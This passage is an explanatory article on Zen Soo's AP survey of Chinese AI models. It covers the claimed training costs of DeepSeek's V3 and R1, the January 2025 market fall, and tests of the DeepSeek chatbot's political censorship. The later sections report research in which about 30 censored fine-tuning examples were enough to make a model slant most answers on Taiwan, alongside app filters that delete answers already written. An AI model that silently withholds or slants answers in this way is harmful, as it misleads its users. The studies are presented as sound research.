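# Zen Soo's reporting on DeepSeek and Chinese AI startups in 2025

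## Who Zen Soo is and what she wrote about DeepSeek

Zen Soo is a journalist who covered technology and business from Hong Kong for the Associated Press (AP). On 28 January 2025, the AP published Soo's *DeepSeek has rattled the AI industry* (2025), a short survey of the leading Chinese AI models. The day before, investors' alarm about the Chinese startup DeepSeek had cut the US chipmaker Nvidia's share price by 17% (Fortune, 2025). Soo covered Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, while her AP colleagues wrote about DeepSeek itself.

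### Career

Soo joined the South China Morning Post, an English-language daily in Hong Kong, in 2015. The Milken Institute's short biography, *Zen Soo*, describes her as a senior technology reporter at the newspaper who wrote about Alibaba, Huawei and startups in Southeast Asia. She and the editor Chua Kong Ho also presented the newspaper's podcast *Inside China Tech*. In one episode, Soo and her guests discussed the arrest of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer.

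Soo seems more likely to have moved to the AP in spring 2020 than in 2019. The author note in the South China Morning Post's *Zen Soo* feed gives her time at the paper as "from 2015 until 2019", but the same feed lists her stories up to 12 April 2020. PBS News' *Zen Soo* page lists an AP story by her from 1 July 2020, on the first arrests under Hong Kong's new national security law.

Soo had already covered Chinese AI at the Post. In November 2019 she reported on how much Chinese AI companies depended on American software. The article opened with an engineer at a Shanghai startup that had built its product on Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, two free libraries for building AI systems. A month later she, Iris Deng and Jane Zhang wrote about Beijing's plan to overtake the US and lead the world in AI by 2030. She returned to both subjects in her DeepSeek article five years later,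 this time writing about dependence on American chips instead of software.

At the AP she covered a much wider range of subjects. She reported on the prosecution of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai in 2020, the sentencing of 45 democracy activists in November 2024, and China's monthly export figures. Insurance Journal carried her stories on the planned share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, and on a suspected Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that was targeting Taiwan. She also wrote regularly about TikTok. Her latest bylines on the author pages of two outlets that carry her AP work are from February 2025. PBS News lists a story from the 5th on the US Postal Service and packages from China, and Fortune's *Zen Soo* page lists one from the 14th on TikTok's return to the US app stores.

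Soo had also covered the public release of an earlier Chinese chatbot, Ernie Bot, by the search company Baidu in August 2023. In *China's Baidu makes AI chatbot Ernie Bot publicly available*, she reported that Baidu's shares rose by over 3% and that the app topped China's chart of free apps by the afternoon. She also noted that Beijing had recently taken steps to regulate the industry. Parts of that story reappear in the 2025 survey.

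### DeepSeek, and some terms

DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with funding from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had set up in 2015 to trade stocks using computer models. According to the AP's profile of him, *Upstart Chinese AI company DeepSeek's founder* (Kurtenbach, 2025), the fund reportedly has $8 billion in assets, even after losses when Chinese regulators cracked down on that kind of trading. By 2022, High-Flyer had also acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors, high-performance chips used to build and run AI systems. DeepSeek launched a model called V3 at Christmas 2024 and R1, the model that caused the stir, on 20 January 2025, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

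V3 and R1 are large language models, AI systems that learn to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. A chatbot is the product people type into, and a model is the system that runs it, though news stories often blur the two, as Soo's article does in places. R1 is a reasoning model, which means its developers trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers, as OpenAI had done with o1. DeepSeek also released R1 with open weights, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Developers who release open weights usually keep the training data to themselves. Reporters tend to call such models "open source", the term Soo uses for Alibaba's models. "Open weights" is the safer term because "openness" in AI can mean many different things, as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI points out.

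The other terms come up in the argument over how DeepSeek built its models. Export controls are the US rules, introduced in October 2022 and later revised, that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market with less bandwidth between chips, but the US government barred its sale to China too in late 2023. Developers measure and price training computation in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

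### Who wrote what at the AP

The AP split the DeepSeek story among several reporters, and it is easy to credit the wrong one.

Matt O'Brien, a technology writer, wrote the general explainer, *What is DeepSeek?* (O'Brien, 2025), on 27 January. It opened with the stock market and the iPhone app store, where DeepSeek's assistant had become the most downloaded free app. O'Brien wrote that some American observers were worried by the idea that a Chinese startup had caught up at a fraction of the cost, but he added "if true". He also consulted outside experts, including Lennart Heim, who told him it was the first time a Chinese company had come "that close within a relatively short time period", as quoted in the Milwaukee Independent's copy of the article.

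On the 28th, Leung (2025) tried the chatbot from Hong Kong in *Chinese tech startup DeepSeek's chatbot sparks discussion about AI competition*. Talking Biz News reports that Kanis Leung, like Soo, came to the AP from the South China Morning Post, which is another reason to check the byline.

Elaine Kurtenbach wrote the profile of Liang from Bangkok, with help from Ken Moritsugu in Beijing. A Manila newspaper's copy is time-stamped 05:32 on 29 January, when it was still the afternoon of the 28th in New York. Kurtenbach did not interview Liang and relied on what he had told Waves, a tech outlet. He said that the work was "mainly driven by curiosity", and that what really separated Chinese AI from American was "the difference between originality and imitation". Kurtenbach also asked DeepSeek's chatbot who Liang was. It first named a different entrepreneur whose name is the same, at least in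 English letters. When she asked where Liang came from and where he had studied, it replied that no public information existed.

Soo's survey came out the same day. None of the material above is hers, including the analysts' comments, the Liang quotations and the chatbot test.

### How Soo's article works

The short article has three parts. Soo opens by reporting that DeepSeek has rattled markets with claims that R1 performs on a par with OpenAI's models "despite using less advanced computer chips and consuming less energy". She adds that this has raised concerns that China may have overtaken the US.

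Soo also covers the Chinese state's role, reporting that a new AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) was created days after the US tightened its chip restrictions. She mentions heavy state investment in semiconductors, talent programs and subsidies from companies, and plans to bring AI into primary and secondary schools. She writes that China regulates AI for safety, privacy and ethics, that the Communist Party controls which topics the models can tackle, and that DeepSeek "shapes its responses to fit those limits".

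Then there are four entries of a paragraph or two each, on Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie Bot, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi.

Soo is fairly careful to attribute companies' claims to them, which helps readers avoid mistaking them for test results. She describes DeepSeek's results as "claims". She writes that ByteDance "says" Doubao 1.5 Pro beats an OpenAI model at coding and reasoning, and that the model needs less costly hardware "according to ByteDance". Moonshot "says" that Kimi k1.5 matches or outperforms o1, and "claims" a lead in mathematics and coding.

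Soo doesn't always attribute claims, though. In the Qwen entry, she states as fact, without a source, that Alibaba's models "can easily handle extremely long questions" and are getting better at understanding complex tasks. This is probably closer to Alibaba's description of its product than to anything an outsider measured. She also gives no source for the user numbers or for Moonshot's valuation of over $3 billion, and she doesn't name anyone who is concerned that China may have overtaken the US.

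Soo had covered the launch of Ernie Bot herself, so her survey entry on it can be checked against her 2023 report. In the survey she calls it the first AI chatbot available to the Chinese public. But she reported in 2023 that two other companies, Baichuan and Zhipu AI, launched their language models the same day, so any lead it had was short. She also writes in the survey that Baidu released the bot to collect "massive real-world human feedback". The same phrase appears in the 2023 report, but there Baidu's chief executive was describing what the release would allow the company to do. The survey turns this expected benefit into the motive, a small change of the kind that happens when reporters condense old copy on deadline.

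Soo names no individuals, quotes no outside analysts and cites no benchmark scores. O'Brien had included analysts' views the day before, and a quick guide to four companies has little room for them. Their absence makes the article weak evidence of how good the models were, though it is good evidence of what Chinese companies were claiming about them in late January 2025. Soo gives no opinion of her own on AI or its risks.

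The phrase "less advanced computer chips" in Soo's opening sentence is part of DeepSeek's account of itself. She does not mention the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had bought before the US restricted them, but Kurtenbach's profile does.

### The two versions

News agencies syndicate their stories, selling them to newspapers and websites that republish them, so a single AP story can exist in dozens of copies. Soo's story exists in at least two wordings.

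The early text appeared on 28 January on the Lincoln Daily News, an Illinois site, under Soo's byline. OrissaPOST in India ran the same text that evening, credited to "AP", and the Sri Lankan magazine LMD also ran it as Associated Press news. A revised text was circulating by 29 January, with nearly all the substantive changes in the Baidu entry.

| | Early text | Later text |
| --- | --- | --- |
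| Heading | Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 | Baidu's Ernie Bot |
| Users | More than 300 million, as of June 2024 | 340 million, as of November 2024 |
| Bot and model | "Ernie Bot 4.0" stands for both | Ernie Bot is based on the Ernie 4.0 language model |
| Claim to match OpenAI | None | Baidu claimed in October 2023 that Ernie 4.0 rivaled "ChatGPT-4" |

The rest is light editing ("video game makers" became "video game creators"). Newsday, the Springfield News-Sun, TribLive and The Star all carry the same changes, so the AP must have made them rather than a local editor.

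The revision is mostly an improvement. It separates the chatbot from its underlying model, which the early text had conflated, and gives a more recent user figure. The added claim has a solid basis. Fortune (2023) reported from an event in Beijing on 17 October 2023 that Baidu's founder, Robin Li, told the audience Ernie had caught up with GPT-4. But the term "ChatGPT-4" mixes up OpenAI's model, GPT-4, with its chatbot, ChatGPT, which is the same confusion the AP had just corrected for Baidu. Neither version makes clear what counts as a user, either. Doubao's figure of 60 million is for monthly active users, so it can't be reliably compared with Baidu's 340 million without knowing whether Baidu counted the same thing.

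None of the four later copies has a note that the text changed. Agencies sometimes label even trivial fixes. A rundown of Chinese models on the site of WDEZ, a US radio station, begins with a notice that the agency had sent the story again to correct transposed letters in the name "Doubao". Without such a notice, two writers can correctly quote what looks like the same AP article and give different figures, 300 million users and 340 million.

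Local editors also introduced differences between copies. The Springfield News-Sun's Associated Press copy has a summary line above the story saying that DeepSeek used "less advanced but more energy-efficient computer chips". This changes Soo's meaning. She wrote that DeepSeek's model consumes less energy, but did not claim that the chips were efficient, and a model can use less energy on ordinary chips if it needs less computation. The Star's *DeepSeek has rattled the AI industry* (2025), a Malaysian reprint from 31 January, drops the headings, converts the investment fund's value into ringgit and uses British spelling, so even a word-for-word quotation from it may not match the American copies. It also keeps the phrase "last week" for the fund and for Doubao's release, which was still correct on the 31st, a Friday, but would have been wrong in any copy that ran a few days later.

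*What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market?* (O'Brien, 2025) also ran on PBS News under another headline, as a "quick guide to the Chinese AI company". The Milwaukee Independent credited the explainer to both O'Brien and its own staff, without marking who wrote which lines.

Soo's article is harder to attribute because the byline differs between copies. Her name is on the Lincoln copy of the early text, but TribLive credits the later text to the Associated Press alone, and The Star signs it "AP". An editor could just as easily have made the changes as Soo. The sensible course is to credit Soo with the article, credit the AP with the line about GPT-4 and the figure of 340 million, and give the outlet and date of the copy one has read.

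## What DeepSeek's models cost and why US tech shares fell

Soo opened by reporting claims that R1 matched OpenAI's models while using less advanced chips and less energy. DeepSeek's papers contain enough detail to check most of this. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and most of R1's cost is the cost of making V3.

### How V3 saves computation

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, to process each token (a word or piece of a word), whereas an ordinary "dense" language model uses all its parameters for every token. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small sub-networks called experts. A routing step picks eight of them for each token, alongside one shared expert that always runs.

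*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation for training V3 at about 250 billion operations per token. It gives 2,448 billion, nearly ten times as much, for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024. The paper's authors work at DeepSeek, but a common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives similar figures of 222 billion for V3 and 2,430 billion for Llama.

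The drawback is that tokens have to move between experts on different chips, which the H800 does slowly. Zhao and colleagues describe the H800 as similar to Nvidia's H100, but with less capacity for 64-bit arithmetic (which AI training hardly uses) and a slower link between chips in the same server, 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. To work around the slow link, DeepSeek's engineers restricted each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled computation to overlap with communication. They also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, which halves the memory the weights need. In trials on earlier models, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

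The chips are "less advanced" mainly in that they exchange data more slowly. O'Brien wrote that the H800 was "not banned in China", which was out of date by January 2025, though DeepSeek could have bought its chips legally before the 2023 ban. The controls may still have had some effect. The V3 team's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the team says "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000.

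### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek published V3's training cost in December 2024. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, Willison called it by far the most interesting detail in the paper. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. That makes 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek used another 124,000 hours to teach the model to handle longer texts and for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour.

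The $2 is an assumed rental price, but DeepSeek didn't rent, since the same passage refers to "our own cluster". If an H800 cost $30,000, a plausible round number, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, excluding servers and a building.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the sum covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Those experiments included trials of 8-bit training on a large model with 230 billion parameters. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users, because it is GPU-hours multiplied by an hourly price.

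The V3 figure is still a reasonable estimate of the cost of one training run, but comparing it with a US company's whole AI budget is misleading. The fair comparison is with another training run. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page for Meta's models, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $62 million, 11 times the figure for V3.

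Estimates of what DeepSeek spent altogether are far higher. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated at the end of January 2025 that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That estimate covers a whole fleet shared with High-Flyer, so both it and the $5.6 million could be right. Interconnects also warned readers that the "narrative of compute numbers" was important to DeepSeek's reporting, though its author admitted he would probably do the same in DeepSeek's position.

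### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with the base version of V3 and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check: 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and about 37,000 questions in science and logic. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For programming, software ran the model's code against test cases. The model earned a further reward for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nobody showed it how to reason. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

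For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training program scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without the format reward, a group with 4 correct answers has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. This method, called group relative policy optimization, needs less computation than older methods that train a second large model alongside the first, because it uses the group average instead.

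The result was a model called R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the AIME, a competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew much longer as it learned to check and revise its work. The answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable worked examples, then alternated further reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples.

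### R1 and o1 compared

These are some of the scores that Guo and colleagues report for R1 and for OpenAI's o1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
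| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

"On a par" is accurate for mathematics and contest programming but not for factual recall, where R1 was 17 points behind o1. DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so they took its scores from OpenAI's reports. Small differences between the two models' scores therefore mean little. The researchers also concede that R1's training data may have included reworded versions of older test questions, since their filter caught only matching runs of words.

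Some outside evidence also came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for writing style. But OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in December, so R1 had caught up with a model OpenAI was selling, but not necessarily with the best it had built.

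R1 and OpenAI's o1 differed much more in price than in scores. At R1's launch, DeepSeek (2025) charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much for each.

A price is weak evidence of a cost, though, since DeepSeek could have been selling at a loss and OpenAI at a large profit. V3 was also still selling at a launch discount on the day of the crash. TechNode's *DeepSeek V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025) reports that the discount ran until 8 February, after which the price of output tokens rose from $0.27 to $1.09 per million.

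### What R1 added to the bill

DeepSeek didn't disclose the cost of turning V3 into R1 until September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. It cost $294,000, for 147,000 GPU-hours at the same assumed rate of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000.

Some news reports made the $294,000 sound like the whole cost. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* called it much lower than the figures reported for US rivals. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compared it with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training his company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about building models from scratch, so the comparable figure for R1 must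 include the cost of training V3. That brings it to about $5.87 million, still without the excluded research. TechSpot also wrote that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, but that accounts for only about $82,000 of the $294,000, because R1-Zero had already used the same chips for 198 hours.

In the Nature paper, DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, which it had used for preparatory experiments on a smaller model. The $294,000 figure covers only H800 hours, so it excludes those experiments.

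### Did it use less energy?

OpenAI hasn't published the training hours or energy use of o1, so nobody outside the company can test this claim as Soo reported it. Llama 3.1 405B is the best available substitute for o1. Microsoft Azure lists a peak power of 700 watts for the H100, the chip Meta used, and the H800 has the same rating.

- V3: 2.788 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 1.95 gigawatt-hours
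- R1's additional training: 0.147 million × 0.7 = 0.10 gigawatt-hours
- Llama 3.1 405B: 30.84 million × 0.7 = 21.6 gigawatt-hours

By this estimate, training R1 took about a tenth of the energy of training Llama, even with V3's training included. The calculation assumes every chip ran at full power and leaves out cooling, networking and failed experiments. Those errors probably affect both companies' figures similarly, so the ratio is more reliable than the totals.

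Almost all of the difference comes from the models' design. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and V3 needs about a tenth as much computation per token as Llama, so an hour on one of DeepSeek's chips did about as much work as an hour on one of Meta's. Llama is therefore a favorable comparison for DeepSeek, because a US company that also used a mixture of experts would have closed much of the gap.

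A model uses energy every time it answers, as well as during training, and R1 writes long answers. The mathematics examples in its fine-tuning data averaged about 6,100 tokens, compared with 1,400 for general questions. Since R1 uses about a tenth as much computation per token as Llama, a 6,100-token answer from R1 takes roughly as much computation as a 600-token answer from Llama. A user who switched to R1 from a dense model that answers briefly might therefore save no energy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 sometimes "overthinks" simple questions. When they mention lower energy use, they are referring to smaller models they trained on R1's output, not to R1 itself. The length of R1's answers matters less in a comparison with o1, which also reasons at length before answering.

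### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Reports in January 2025 suggested another explanation for the low cost. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, OpenAI's researchers reportedly believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. If so, OpenAI had in effect paid for some of R1's development.

DeepSeek's researchers told the referees during the Nature review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that V3's base model had been trained on AI-generated text from the web, and the paper mentions web pages with "a significant number" of answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say they did not deliberately include such text.

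The denial covers only reasoning examples and the base model's training text. R1 also learned from about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, for which DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, which it hasn't published. Still, the central claim about reasoning has good support. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be 100% sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggest the recipe is good enough without OpenAI's output. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, as saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review.

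OpenAI repeated the allegation in a February 2026 memo to the US House select committee on China. The replications can't settle the dispute, because they show only that DeepSeek could have built R1's reasoning without copying. DeepSeek lets anyone distill R1, and its launch announcement said developers could train other models on R1's output.

### 27 January 2025

Almost all of the technical information was already public on the Monday when the market fell. V3's cost had been public for a month and the R1 paper for a week, but attention to them had grown. Over the weekend the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite launch of 1957.

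Nvidia's 17% fall cut its market value by close to $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any US company until then. The tech-heavy Nasdaq composite index fell 3.1%. Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that AI companies would keep buying more and more of its chips. If DeepSeek could match o1 after training on about 2,000 of them, that assumption looked doubtful, and so did plans like the $500 billion AI investment by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that President Trump had just promoted. Trump called the news "positive" if accurate, because "you won't be spending as much and you'll get the same result."

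Several analysts, including Stacy Rasgon, who covers the chip industry at the research firm Bernstein, told O'Brien or wrote that the reaction was overblown. Rasgon said DeepSeek's models were "fantastic", "but they aren't miracles either", and that they used no secret techniques. He thought the prices had "freaked people out" and admitted he had no idea what DeepSeek's economics looked like. His caution was justified, since the mixture-of-experts design DeepSeek used was already familiar.

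Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, was more impressed. He had believed nobody could catch OpenAI, but said, "turns out this is not completely the case." He also thought other US companies probably had similar models they hadn't released.

DeepSeek published the R1 paper on the day of Trump's inauguration. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the innovation real but the timing "political in nature". He said that making US export controls look futile was an important goal of Chinese foreign policy. The date fits his reading, but it's weak evidence of intent.

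Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", and said it was built with computing power that was "fully export control compliant". O'Brien explained test-time scaling as models showing their train of thought and then training on it, which isn't quite right. The term means using more computation while a model answers, which was reassuring for Nvidia because it sells the chips that do this computation.

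### Fewer chips or more?

The investors who sold were assuming that AI companies would do the same work with fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued the opposite, citing the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Nadella expected AI use to grow in the same way as the technology became more efficient. Companies could also use the computing power they saved to train larger models, and reasoning models use some of it to write longer answers.

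Spending on AI has since grown, as Nadella predicted. Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. By early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centers and their equipment. Cheaper models may not have caused this growth, because the same companies were already expanding quickly before DeepSeek became widely known. But the figures are strong evidence against the forecast behind the sell-off, that efficiency gains as large as DeepSeek's would soon leave Nvidia with fewer customers.

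## How DeepSeek's chatbot answers questions censored in China

Soo wrote that the Communist Party decides which topics Chinese models can discuss, and that DeepSeek complies. Later tests support her, although the Party also controls what the models say about the topics they do discuss. For example, DeepSeek's chatbot often answers questions about Taiwan by giving the government's position.

### China's rules for chatbots

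The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national and personal virtues, and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm, which in practice means getting approval before launch. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend the service of a company that refuses to comply.

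The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. As written, they don't require DeepSeek to censor answers for a user in New York. It probably censors them anyway because it offers much the same service everywhere.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued detailed rules in April 2025 in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft it. The standard took effect that November, but it built on a technical document from February 2024, so companies were probably following similar rules when R1 came out. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Each company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords and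 updates it weekly.

A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one test set but no more than 5% in another, which includes questions about China's system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refuses everything would therefore fail, which gives companies a reason to train models to recite official positions instead of declining to answer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the requirements, considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter ones.

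### Kanis Leung's five questions

For her AP article of 28 January 2025, Leung compared DeepSeek's and ChatGPT's answers to five questions.

| Question | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does Winnie the Pooh mean in China? | A cartoon character that children and families love, followed by a passage on the government's efforts to provide a "wholesome cyberspace" | A symbol of satire and resistance, because internet users compare President Xi Jinping to the bear |
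| Who is the current US president? | Joe Biden | Joe Biden |
| What happened during the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square? | "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." | A detailed account of what led to the crackdown and what followed, with casualty estimates |
| What is the state of US-China relations? | One of the world's most important relationships, which China wants to base on "mutual respect" and "win-win cooperation" | A complex mix of economic interdependence and rivalry, with tensions over Taiwan and the South China Sea |
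| Is Taiwan part of China? | Yes, since ancient times | It depends on one's perspective: China claims Taiwan, which operates as a "de facto independent country" |

Leung matched some of DeepSeek's wording to official sources. A Foreign Ministry official had used several of the phrases about US-China relations at a news conference in 2021, and the Taiwan answer closely resembled a government document from 2022.

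Both chatbots named Joe Biden as the US president, though he had left office the week before. Both said their latest data was from October 2023 and advised users to check. The question works as a control because it shows that a chatbot can give a false answer about politics without censorship.

Leung's five questions are enough to show that DeepSeek's chatbot withheld or slanted answers that ChatGPT gave in full, since one clear case would suffice. But the four slanted or missing answers out of five don't measure how often this happens, because four of the questions concerned subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, and a chatbot may answer differently on the next try. The test also couldn't show whether the censorship came from the model or from the app around it.

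### Filters in the app and behavior in the model

Other reporters who tested the chatbot that week saw answers disappear. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune that R1 on DeepSeek's website began writing about the Tiananmen massacre, then replaced the text with the "beyond my current scope" message that Leung got. The news agency AFP, in a test the Taipei Times published, received an accurate list of alleged abuses in Xinjiang, but it disappeared after a couple of seconds. The model had evidently written these answers before something else removed them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes such deletions to filters on DeepSeek's servers, which monitor both questions and answers in the official app.

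Other answers came from the model itself. When AFP and Radio Free Asia asked about 4 June 1989 for *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?*, the chatbot replied that it was an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues got the same sentence from R1 in *R1dacted* (2025) and found that the censorship persists when people download the full model and run it privately. One of their examples, an answer on Taiwan, contains a line that Leung had quoted, describing people on both sides of the strait as "connected by blood, jointly committed to the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". Leung's five questions therefore probably triggered both a filter, on Tiananmen, and trained behavior, on Taiwan.

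In the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected, R1 left its usual reasoning blank and gave a stock reply. About 97% of these replies were positive statements about China, and fewer than 3% were outright refusals.

Meyer also tried a small version with eight billion parameters on his laptop. It answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, though it balked when he asked whether Xi had done any bad things. This version is not R1, so its answers don't show that all the censorship is in the app. Meyer explained that DeepSeek made its small versions by distilling R1 into existing open models, Qwen and Meta's Llama. Naseh and colleagues tested six of these versions on prompts that R1 censors, and each censored 0.3% or less. The examples DeepSeek used to train them probably contained very few censored answers.

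A few censored training examples would have been enough to produce this behavior. When the same researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its performance in mathematics hardly declined.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far each model's answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China differed from those of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed significantly, but those from the copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not. This doesn't fit the explanation that the behavior is in the weights, because Amazon's copy should then show it too. Companies that host a model can add their own instructions or adjust it, which might explain the difference, but nobody has shown that Amazon did so.

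### How often it happens

Researchers have measured censorship rates from about 2% to nearly 100%, depending on the questions and on what they count as censorship. Naseh and colleagues reported the highest rates. Their set of 10,030 English prompts includes only those that R1 censored and that three other models did not flag as harmful, so R1's 100% rate on that set follows from how they selected the prompts. Their more informative test used 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories, and about two-thirds of those on the Great Leap Forward, the category with the lowest rate.

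Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara got much lower figures from the same model in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material censored in China that Naseh's team had also used. R1 returned an error or a blank for only 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11%), its answer contained none of the topic's keywords, although its reasoning had mentioned them. None of the 20 control topics produced either result.

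Different definitions of censorship explain much of the gap. Naseh and colleagues counted a stock patriotic answer as censorship, while Qiu and colleagues would not have if it repeated a keyword. But the definitions don't explain why R1 wrote out its reasoning for nearly all of Qiu's topics and almost none of Naseh's questions.

The most careful comparison is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and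 foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse in general. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. They tested the models through a programming interface, so they would have missed answers that DeepSeek's app deletes.

The US government has tested later versions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by the US standards institute's AI center (CAISI), reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did. The commerce secretary, whose department oversees the center, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The department was hardly neutral, but the result agrees with Pan and Xu's. In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2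 Thinking* called R1-0528, an updated R1, the most censored Chinese model the center had tested. The center's May 2026 report on a newer model, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, covers only capability and cost.

### Does the language of the question matter?

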